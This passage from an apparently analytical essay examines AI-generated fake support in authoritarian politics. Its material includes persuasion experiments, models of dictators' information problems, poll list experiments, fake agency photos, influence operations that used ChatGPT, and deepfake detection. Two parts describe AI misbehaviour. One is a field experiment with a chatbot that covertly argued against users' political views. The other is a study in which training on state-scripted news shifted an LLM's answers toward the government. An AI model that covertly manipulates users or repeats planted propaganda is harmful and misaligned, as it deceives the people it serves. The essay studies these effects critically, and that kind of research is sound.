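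The number of AI agents in a group also matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an ambiguous geometric shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the game paired participants at random, then showed partners each other's descriptions and how similar they were. Groups slowly settled on a common way of describing the shape.

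When AI agents made up 12.5 percent of a group, its members agreed 8 percent more strongly than all-human groups did, and they used human descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit." Agreement fell by 23 percent when a third of the members were agents and by 14.5 percent when half were. At 75 percent agents, agreement was strong again, but people had adopted the agents' vocabulary of triangles and squares. They had at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, then accepted it as it came to seem normal for the group.

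Chen and colleagues also told the agents in some groups to stick to their own wording. When these stubborn agents made up a third of a group, agreement fell by a further 9.6 percent compared with ordinary agents. The agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the words, more than doubled. So personas that keep repeating a line might make a community less united while steering what it talks about.

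Players in this game risked nothing by calling a shape a rabbit, and they had a reason to match their partners. People talking about their government have much stronger reasons to resist or to pretend. The result is most useful as a warning against assuming that each additional fake participant has the same effect as the last. A few agents helped people agree with one another, but it took a large majority of agents to replace what people would otherwise have agreed on.

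### Why weak persuasion does not settle the question

The largest field experiment on covert AI persuasion found that it changed people's views very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was an opening in a conversation. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, until a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

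Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform. When the subject did come up, the chatbot's sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users were still more likely than the control group to call the covert chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it.

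Displays of support can deter protest without persuading anyone. Huang's participants thought worse of the regime after reading propaganda and were still less willing to protest. A reader can reject every argument on a page of apparently independent comments and still think that most people support the government. A chatbot that argues against basic income, by contrast, gives its user no information about how many other people oppose it.

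Small average effects can also have large consequences in a cascade. Fooling only the citizen with a threshold of 5 halved the protest. With different thresholds, the same mistake would have reduced it by one person or not at all. An average shift in opinion is therefore a poor guide to protest turnout, which depends on whose expectations change, though it is a fair guide to an election, where each vote counts equally.

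The finding about exposure is harder to dismiss. Fake comments can appear without a user raising the subject, but people still have to see them, which limited the Internet Research Agency in 2016. Detection may also backfire, as it did with chatbots. Users who noticed a slight bias in a chatbot viewed it less favourably, and readers who notice fake loyalists may become suspicious of all supportive comments. That would weaken the display of support, but it wouldn't make the missing protesters visible again.

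None of these experiments measured the effect of a synthetic display on protest under an authoritarian regime. The Chinese surveys asked about protest but used ordinary state media, and the Hong Kong study used true information. The AI experiments measured policy opinions, confidence or the wording of descriptions. Separate findings support individual steps in the argument that synthetic displays deter protest, from the AIPasta experiment on false consensus to the 2018 survey on expectations about other people. But the Hong Kong students reacted to such expectations in the opposite way, so the findings can't simply be combined to support the whole argument.

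A direct test would show some people a synthetic display, others a real one and others nothing, then measure how many protesters each group expected, whether they planned to protest, and whether they went. The crowd estimates would separate people who were deterred because they felt alone from people who came to like the government. Researchers could also tell some participants that a display was fake, to see whether they became willing to protest again or still assumed that everyone else believed it.

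A test of whether fabricated displays of support deter protest would be difficult to run where it matters most. Participants would have to admit to attending an illegal protest, which would endanger them if the police obtained their answers. Showing people fabricated loyalists just before a real protest might also keep some of them at home, which would help the government. Asking about a hypothetical protest would avoid that harm, but people's answers may be very different from what they would do on the day.

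## What officials and the ruler learn from staged support

Most dictators who lose power lose it to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a regular procedure such as an election. Of the 303 whose cause of departure was clear, insiders such as ministers, colleagues or officers removed 205 (68 percent), popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

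These are counts of fallen leaders, and a regime can outlast its leader. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which Svolik counts as a coup, the Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 27 years. Crowds cheering for the Party would not have helped Khrushchev, which may be one reason so many displays of support carry the ruler's own face. The categories also overlap. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell to a popular uprising in 1989, but only after the army refused to keep using force against the protesters.

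Staged support can keep officials working if it convinces them that the ruler will last. *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control* (Gehlbach and Simpser, 2015) presents a formal model of this for rigged elections. As a simplified example, suppose a governor can break a strike for the ruler and will be promoted for it if the ruler survives. The promotion is worth 10 to the governor, and the effort and risk are a loss of 4 whether or not the ruler survives. The governor therefore breaks the strike only if the chance of survival is above 0.4. If a huge election victory raises the governor's estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, the governor breaks the strike, which makes the ruler's survival even more likely. Gehlbach and Simpser find that manipulation is more likely when officials depend on the ruler for their careers.

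### When officials know how the display was made

A governor who helped rig a national election has no reason to take the result as proof of the ruler's popularity. He can still learn from it, because rigging a national vote takes thousands of officials. Each knows what happened in one district and can infer from the published total that officials elsewhere complied too. An AI-generated crowd doesn't require this cooperation, so officials who know it was generated learn almost nothing from it about their colleagues.

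Not all officials know where a clip of a supportive crowd came from. The staff who made it know, while a general may only suspect that it was staged. A coup usually needs several generals, so each must also guess what the others think, and may hold back if they seem to believe the crowd is real. This presumed influence is probably weaker among generals than among strangers online, because generals meet and can see for themselves who wins promotion and which units obey orders.

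Officials can also learn from a display they know is fake. If generated clips begin to show the ruler's son beside him, officials can guess who the heir is. They may also notice something the ruler would prefer to hide. If a ministry fills the main square every July but one year releases a generated video instead, the people who used to bus in the crowds may conclude that the ruler doubted enough people would come. The video could therefore worry the civil service even if it reassures television viewers.

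### Praise that harms the flatterer

Officials also produce displays of support for the ruler to see. Political scientist Victor Shih's *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008) explains what a Chinese leader might learn from them, and Zeng summarizes the argument in *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*. After Mao Zedong's death, the Communist Party developed rules against personality cults, so colleagues may despise an official who gushes over a senior leader. If that leader falls, rival factions are also unlikely to recruit the official. An official with doubts about the leader would not want to take these risks, so the leader can reasonably infer that those who take them are loyal.

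Shih tested the argument on provincial newspapers from 2000 to 2004, when officials were promoting the "Three Represents", Jiang Zemin's signature doctrine. Newspapers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés repeated it more than those in other provinces. Zeng examined newspapers from nearly every province between 2005 and 2012, under Jiang's successor Hu Jintao, but found that Hu's protégés were less likely to echo his main slogan than officials with weaker ties to him.

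Zeng suggests that known followers had other ways to prove their loyalty, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting the patron's family businesses. Officials outside the faction had fewer opportunities, so they used the slogans to try to join it. A leader who only counted slogans therefore could not have told devoted followers from ambitious outsiders.

Flattery also loses value as more people offer it, so officials must go to greater extremes to stand out. *The Real Inflation Crisis* (2021), a blog post, calls this "flattery inflation" and cites the economist Paul Krugman, who recommends Marquez's *The mechanisms of cult production* (2020) on the subject. According to Isegoria's *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality*, a ruler who does not start to believe the praise can gauge support by comparing how extravagant different officials' praise is, which the public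 cannot easily do.

Language models make praise easier to write, but the effort of writing was never the main burden in Shih's argument. An official who signs a generated ode is still on record as having praised the leader, and rivals can hold that against the official later. This risk falls if everyone knows that press offices produce such odes automatically, because colleagues may then treat them as paperwork. Inside Story argues that grotesque praise is credible precisely because it damages the flatterer's reputation with other people. A ruler learns little from praise that does no such damage.

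The amount of praise loses its value as a signal sooner than a signature does, because software could fill a provincial newspaper with the leader's slogan overnight. A governor could order thousands of comments from invented people and privately take credit for them, without risking public embarrassment.

Rulers may then demand proof that software cannot supply, much as employers wanted evidence that took more effort to produce once AI had improved job applications. *The Real Inflation Crisis* mentions that officials can show loyalty by harming others. If speeches no longer prove loyalty, jailing a critic could become a more useful way to impress the ruler. This is speculation, but it would mean that easily produced praise endangers people outside its audience.

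### The dictator's dilemma

People who fear a ruler hide their opinions from the ruler as well as from one another. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in a 1998 book that a more powerful dictator therefore has "more reason" to be afraid, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma.

Ceaușescu is the usual example. In August 1968 tens of thousands of Romanians cheered in Bucharest's Palace Square as he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. Party officials had hastily assembled a crowd of about 100,000, and it jeered him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. He and his wife were executed four days after the speech. A generated crowd would not have jeered, and he would have learned nothing from its support.

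Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, asked whether repression really makes a ruler less secure. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both begin with the same probability p that he is. A popular ruler always receives a display of support, and an unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. After a display, both sides put the chance that the ruler is popular at

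p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler then decides whether to deploy the security forces in advance. Deployment always prevents a challenge, but it is costly, though less so in repressive regimes that keep such forces ready. If the ruler doesn't deploy them, the opposition may challenge at a cost of k, and it wins if the ruler is unpopular. Holding power is worth 1, so the opposition challenges when the chance that the ruler is unpopular is greater than k.

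Suppose p is 0.4 and k is 0.3. The other numbers in this table are also illustrative.

| Repression | q | Cost of deploying | Chance ruler is popular, after a display | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.77 | No deployment, no challenge |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | No deployment, opposition challenges |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.43 | Ruler deploys, no challenge |

Rulers fall only in the medium case. Deployment would give the ruler a payoff of 0.4, so he accepts a 0.57 chance that the support is real, and loses power 43 percent of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu lost a gamble of this kind. The highly repressive ruler is safe, but often deploys when he doesn't need to. In the low case, the opposition believes the display, which protects the ruler even when the display is false.

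Generative AI could raise q without lowering the cost of deploying security forces. If a mildly repressive regime flooded the internet with invented supporters and raised q from 0.2 to 0.5, the opposition would stop believing the display of support. Deployment would still cost 0.9, so the ruler would have to gamble, as in the medium case.

### Whether AI can find out what people think

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn the concentration of information in authoritarian states from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion*, arguing that officials falsify figures that affect their careers, so software that learns from those figures will learn the falsehoods too. Every country has biased data, but authoritarian countries have fewer open critics who can point out the errors before they compound. Farrell (2023),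 in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, described the essay's bold arguments as "plausibility claims".

Farrell thought the political scientist Eddie Yang had better evidence. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. Adding more Weibo posts to its training data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users avoided.

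In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this trade-off the "authoritarian data problem". Yang and Roberts (2023) use the phrase more broadly in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. They are concerned that censored text from autocracies affects AI systems built in democracies, and that free text from democracies improves the AI that autocracies use for repression. Yang's Twitter result is an example of the second effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that citizens keep inventing homophones, puns and euphemisms to evade detection, so a censorship model needs to keep learning new ones.

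Yang tested how well software recognises forbidden posts, which is a different task from estimating how many people support the government. Both tasks are harder when people don't write what they think, so a regime that struggles with the first may well struggle with the second. Synthetic displays could make estimates of support worse. Software that estimates public opinion from online posts would count the regime's own personas as citizens unless the propaganda department told the analysts which accounts to leave out. If these personas posted on foreign platforms, they would also contaminate the data that improved Yang's model.

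### Private polls, elections and informants

Rulers can gauge public opinion privately while staging displays of support for everyone else. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run petition systems and conduct opinion polls that only officials may read. *Authoritarian Elections*, a theoretical study, argues that a strong but unpopular dictator can use an election to learn the real level of support, keep it secret and publish a fraudulent result. One reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of local reports and informants, and may not need especially good data.

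Dictators can learn something about public opinion from secret polls and semi-competitive elections, and for many decisions a rough idea is enough. But keeping a poll's results secret doesn't protect respondents, who still have to trust the interviewer. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that rulers in repressive countries mistrust polls and even private conversations with old acquaintances. They also note that Ceaușescu arguably had no semi-competitive election to learn from.

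Surveillance has a different weakness, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and a system judges 99 percent of people correctly. Among a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about 1 percent of the people it flags are threats. AI is much more useful for following a known suspect than for finding an unknown one. A ruler who wants to know only the overall level of discontent could in principle subtract the expected errors, but those errors change as people learn what the system looks for.

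### When officials mislead the ruler

Even a good informant network depends on officials who pass on bad news. *Juking the Stats*, a study of China, explains why they may not. Superiors judge lower officials by economic statistics because audits are expensive, which gives those officials a reason to alter the statistics. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same incentive in surveillance, where local officials may suppress alerts if the centre demands stability and inflate them if it demands vigilance. Vendors also oversell their systems, and computer results can look more reliable than the data behind them.

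Officials can easily fake support. Suppose the centre ranks ten governors by the number of friendly comments from their provinces, and each province has 20,000 genuine ones. If one governor adds 80,000 generated comments, the other nine look disloyal, so they do the same. The centre then sees a million comments, of which 200,000 are genuine, and any differences in its ranking reflect only how many comments each governor generated. A ruler can correct for exaggeration if every governor exaggerates equally, but otherwise the angriest province may have the most enthusiastic comments.

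The model of the dictator's dilemma can be adapted to show how hidden fakery could bring down a ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler and the opposition have the same information. Suppose instead that governors have secretly raised q to 0.9, the ruler still thinks it is 0.2, and deploying the security forces costs 0.5. With the right figure, he would put his chance of being popular at 0.43 and deploy them. With the wrong one, he puts it at 0.77, expects no challenge and does not deploy them. If the opposition knows about the fakes, it challenges him, and he has a 57 percent chance of falling.

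A ruler who controls the platforms can order engineers to check whether the commenters are real, which outsiders cannot do. But the ruler learns only what the engineers are willing to report. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theory of how that willingness disappears. Repression raises what a dictator stands to lose, so he puts loyalty above competence when choosing subordinates, and bad decisions become more likely. The theory concerns policy mistakes in general and doesn't depend on AI.

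AI-made support may have misled a ruler in this way, but this is still conjecture. Anastasopoulos and Lian give evidence of a related kind of manipulation in Henan province in 2022, where local officials reportedly falsified the COVID health codes of bank depositors, turning them red to stop the depositors travelling to a protest. The officials did not need AI to do this. Donald Trump reposted content from one of the synthetic influencers who praised him in 2026, but this doesn't show that he thought she was real.

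## Whether foreign observers are misled

Foreigners have less reason than a ruler's own officials to fear bringing bad news, but they know much less about how a display of support came about. Journalists have to decide whether to call a government popular, diplomats advise on whether to recognise the winner of a disputed election, and intelligence analysts assess whether a regime would survive a crisis. Pollsters need frank answers, and investors who lend to a government for ten years want to know whether it will last long enough to repay them. A foreign government considering backing an opposition movement has to judge both whether people dislike the regime and whether soldiers would keep obeying it. Outsiders seriously misjudged such things long before AI, as the CIA did with the Shah in 1977.

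Some aid decisions depend almost by rule on visible indicators. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, note that the US Millennium Challenge Corporation, which gives grants to poorer countries, uses Freedom House's indices to decide which countries are eligible. They also cite research finding that the World Bank cuts aid to countries that the UN's human rights body has shamed. But in their model, a regime that finds it easier to hide repression may repress more while showing less of it, and so look more tolerant. They estimate that total repression in Russia stayed close to its maximum from 2020 to 2025, while the visible part grew.

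Unlike concealment, which removes evidence against a regime, a synthetic display of support adds evidence in its favour. But the indices rely mainly on human rights reports and the judgement of country experts, so a fake rally would have to mislead the report writers and experts before it affected a grant.

### Pictures from a photo agency

Newsrooms get most of their foreign pictures from agencies and can't examine each one. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026. In Germany, a legal principle called agency privilege generally lets media outlets trust material from agencies they work with.

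In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. The Iranian agency SalamPix had supplied them to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to ANP and to the German picture agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. The Dutch broadcaster RTL found that it had used three of the fakes, and the magazine Der Spiegel found others. DW removed all the SalamPix pictures it had published and added corrections. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* also names Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Welt and several public broadcasters.

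An editor who would have hesitated to use a picture from an unknown Iranian agency received it from dpa. A reader who saw SalamPix pictures in three newspapers might have taken the repetition as confirmation, although all three got them from the same supplier.

Few of the fakes that journalists described look like displays of support. One shows a street after a missile strike, with meaningless squiggles where the writing should be. Another shows a gunman with two different feet, captioned as Iranian security forces firing on protesters on 8 January 2026. The forensics company Neuramancer examined five pictures for Der Spiegel and, according to The Decoder, judged three of them likely to be AI-generated. Two of those were an aerial shot of an Iranian aircraft carrier and a photograph of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with his son. The carrier picture might make Iran's armed forces look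 strong, but the gunman picture makes the government look brutal, so the government seems unlikely to have commissioned it. SalamPix may just have wanted dramatic pictures to sell.

The affair therefore shows that synthetic pictures can pass through several professional agencies, but not that a regime used them to look popular. A generated picture of a loyalist crowd could have done the same. It might have stayed in the agencies' databases for a long time, since DW found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture of a protest in November 2022. ANP withdrew its 1,000 pictures on suspicion, so it probably withdrew some genuine ones.

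### Invented experts and reporters

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups that used ChatGPT to get past editors. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact at 5 on a six-point scale and the Iranian operation's at 4. Most campaigns OpenAI had tracked before scored 1 or 2.

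The Iranian group invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of their articles between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly on the conflict between Iran and the United States. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review, so that placement did not involve fooling an editor.

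The same group's social media comments drew few likes or replies. OpenAI concluded that campaigns aimed at established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* described an operation that used social media accounts and websites, and most of its posts got little or no response. A few articles in real publications may therefore reach more foreigners than thousands of friendly comments. But even the published articles often drew little reaction, and nobody measured whether readers changed their minds.

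The Russian group ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented head called Mia Clark. It hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, to write most of what the centre published. The group also made fake recordings, including one that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial. OpenAI treats such denials as a sign of reach. They show that officials thought people might believe the recording, but a survey of how many people did would be stronger evidence.

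Neither operation was mainly meant to show support for a regime, and the Russian one concentrated on damaging Ukraine's reputation. Its most successful trick was to stage support for Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, in order to provoke a hostile reaction. The operatives told their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities on Ukraine that featured Bandera. A Peruvian newspaper confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet wrote about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. The trick depended on impersonating officials and could have worked without AI. OpenAI also found that the operatives claimed credit for events they had not caused,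 so their superiors may have had an inflated idea of what the operation achieved.

An earlier Russian operation came closer to manufacturing an image of national strength. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably, along with hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One article on Germany called the country's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light.

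The operators used ChatGPT mostly for posts that advertised the site, and few people saw them. An index could still have a longer effect than the posts if a hurried analyst copied a ranking into a briefing. Some genuine organisations guard against invented experts. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, for example, surveys people who monitor abuses and finds them through trusted partners because it can't vet everybody itself. This caution limits its coverage, and it has no ratings for Russia or Iran.

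### What fear does to a poll

A good poll should be harder to stage than a crowd, because the pollster chooses who answers. People may still lie to the interviewer, which is why EUvsDisinfo doubted the Russian figure of 71 percent support for the war. A list experiment, in which people say only how many names on a list they support, can test for such lies.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments in early 2015 with the Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster. In one survey, a random half of the sample saw three politicians' names and said they supported 1.11 of them on average. The other half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's and said they supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies 81 percent support for Putin, compared with 86 percent when interviewers asked about him directly. Four such experiments put his support between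 79 and 81 percent.

The method can err in both directions. It doesn't protect people who support none of the politicians, because answering "zero" gives away that they oppose Putin. Some of them may say "one" to be safe. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo by the same scholars, works out the worst case. Between 33 and 37 percent of the people who saw Putin's name in the January survey answered "one". If all of them actually supported nobody, his real support would be only 44 to 47 percent. But then nobody who answered "one" could have supported only Putin, which is hard to believe.

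People also tend to undercount as a list gets longer, which makes the added politician look less popular. Frye and colleagues called this artificial deflation and tested for it with Fidel Castro, assuming Russians had no reason to lie about him. Castro's support was 60 percent when interviewers asked directly and 51 percent in the list experiment, a gap about as large as Putin's.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their work between late 2020 and mid-2022, after the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and then after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gaps reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) were much larger, and again they were not unique to Putin.

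| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Anyone who takes the 2021 gap between Putin's support in direct questions and in list experiments as the share of people who lied has to believe that about as many lied about Brezhnev, who died in 1982. They also have to explain why the two methods found about the same support for Navalny, when backing him was much riskier. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they don't rule out some lying.

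How much of Putin's reported support could be lying depends on the format of the experiment. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in June 2022 leaves 7 points. In a second version, which replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so nothing is left after the subtraction. The margins of error are wide enough that either result could be chance. The rise in Putin's support after the invasion is better established, because a constant bias cancels out when surveys are compared. Between June 2021 and June 2022, his support rose by 15 points both on the direct question and in the experiment that listed him with past leaders.

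These results concern one leader in one country, and they don't cover people who refuse to be interviewed. Sincere answers also don't necessarily reflect freely formed opinions, since state media shape what Russians know about Putin. Buckley and colleagues found that information about his popularity changed genuine support for him, so a published figure of 84 percent may help sustain that support.

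### Survey answers from software

Levada's interviewers question people in person, but foreign researchers who can't send interviewers into a country often survey people online, where software can pose as a citizen and fill in the questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 real people answer an online poll and 46 percent approve of the president. If someone adds 150 AI respondents who all approve, approval rises to 610 out of 1,150, or 53 percent.

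A list experiment can reveal that people are lying, but it wouldn't detect these AI respondents. Suppose they split evenly between the experiment's two groups, and those who see the president's name add one to their count. The experiment then gives 53 percent, the same as the direct question. A researcher checking whether fear had inflated the president's support would conclude that the support was real. An online poll from an authoritarian country therefore needs a check on whether respondents are real people as well as whether they are frank.

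### Asking a chatbot about a country

An investor or junior diplomat who wants a quick briefing may ask a chatbot. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether governments already affect the answers through the models' training text. Yang also found that censorship degrades censors' own AI.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most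 of them.

Researchers gave Llama 2, an openly available model, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy. Training on the same amount of ordinary Chinese web text didn't change the original answer.

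Companies don't disclose what they train on, so the evidence on commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then had nine research assistants compare translated pairs of answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time on subjects unrelated to China. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to describe the governments of those with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. That pattern could have other causes, but together with the training experiment it suggests that state media is a likely cause.

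Most foreign observers will ask chatbots in English and get the less flattering answer. Emigrants are more exposed, as are specialists who ask in the local language expecting to get closer to local opinion. Comparing the answers shows only which is more favourable, and the English one may be too unfavourable. Unlike readers of a Chinese state newspaper, chatbot users usually don't know whose views they are getting.

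Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far but worry that governments will start to seek it. They expect it to be strongest where an institution publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently and uses a language that is scarce in the training data. AI makes it easier to publish a great deal. But the swarm varies its wording to avoid detection, which conflicts with consistent phrasing, so a campaign designed to fool people on social media may not be the best one for influencing chatbots.

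### When observers see fakes everywhere

Analysts who know about staged rallies and frightened respondents can also discount apparent support too heavily. Rozenas's formula for rigged votes gives a rough idea of the size of the mistake if r stands for the share of opponents who tell an interviewer that they support the ruler. A poll result of 84 percent then means real support of about 82 percent if r is 0.1, and 60 percent if r is 0.6. An analyst who assumes 0.6 when r is 0.1 will think the regime far weaker than it is. Frye and colleagues came close to this mistake. They write that without the tests on Castro and the others, they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims about how many Russians were lying.

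Genuine pictures meet the same suspicion. In EDMO's *The First AI War*, the Iranian fact-checkers of Factnameh say they expected a flood of old footage when explosions hit Tehran in June 2025, but found mostly authentic pictures from residents, some of which people falsely called fake. Politicians can encourage this reaction. During the 2026 war, The Decoder reports, President Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without evidence, accused Western media of working closely with Tehran. The head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Such pressure gives editors a reason to drop a real picture of a pro-government crowd.

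A government that overrates a regime's support may abandon an opposition that could have won. One that underrates it may encourage an uprising that the regime can crush, or expect sanctions to bring the regime down within months. Observers can make the second error even when they recognize that a show of support is fake. In 2020, they had good evidence that Lukashenko's official 80 percent of the vote was false, but they couldn't tell from it whether the police would stay loyal.

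### Decisions that rested on a synthetic display

The published accounts of SalamPix and of the operations that OpenAI exposed mention no case in which a decision on recognition, sanctions, aid or support for an opposition depended on a synthetic display. The decisions they record are smaller. Editors published AI-generated pictures as news and later withdrew them, picture agencies blocked SalamPix, and outlets printed articles credited to people who didn't exist. The Bolivian government responded to a fake recording, and one member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban because of an event that Russian operatives said they had arranged.

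Larger decisions may have rested on fakes without anyone finding out, since governments rarely publish the evidence behind them and successful fakes are the least likely to be exposed. But a foreign ministry, unlike a newspaper reader, can usually ask its embassy whether a rally took place. A synthetic display is therefore more likely to affect policy indirectly, through press coverage that influences legislators, as the story from Peru did in Poland.

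## How audiences react when they expect fakes

Most people who see a clip of a rally can't ask an embassy whether it is real, and many now expect some clips to be fake. They can react by spotting a particular fake, distrusting the source that published it, or distrusting everything they see on a screen.

Honest displays regain their value only if audiences can spot fakes. In the earlier example of 100 regimes, 36 strong ones and 51 weak ones staged displays, and viewers who couldn't tell them apart put the chance that such a regime was strong at 0.41. Suppose the strong regimes filled a square and the weak ones generated a crowd. A viewer who spots every fake knows that a strong regime is behind each of the 36 real crowds, so a strong regime gains something by paying to fill the square.

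A viewer who stops believing state television discards the 36 real crowds along with the 51 fakes and returns to their initial estimate of 0.40. Ignoring a broadcaster that has faked crowds is sensible, but it means a strong regime gains nothing from a real rally unless a source the viewer still trusts, such as a foreign reporter, also films it. Viewers who distrust every source will ignore the reporter's film too.

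### How well people spot fakes

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged whether silent five-second clips of one person speaking were real. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The volunteers spotted 52.6 percent of these fakes and accepted 76.0 percent of the real clips as real. In the same sessions, they spotted 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two other collections, which relied on techniques such as face swaps and animated faces. They accepted real clips from all three collections at about the same rate, so the lower detection rate for the *DF26* fakes comes from their better quality rather than from more trusting viewers.

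Detection rates varied greatly by generator. Volunteers spotted 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2 percent of those that LTX 2.3, an openly available model, made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0 percent of the real clips fake, so they apparently could not tell the LTX clips from real ones, though the LTX figure is based on only 107 answers.

A propagandist could animate a photograph of a real rally in the same way. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found that clips made from a still image with an earlier LTX model were the easiest to spot, at 79 percent. The two studies used different footage, so the comparison is rough. The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* did worse with "outpainting", which extends a real video beyond the edge of its frame and could make a real crowd look larger. They spotted 49 percent of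 these clips overall and 32 percent of those based on historical footage.

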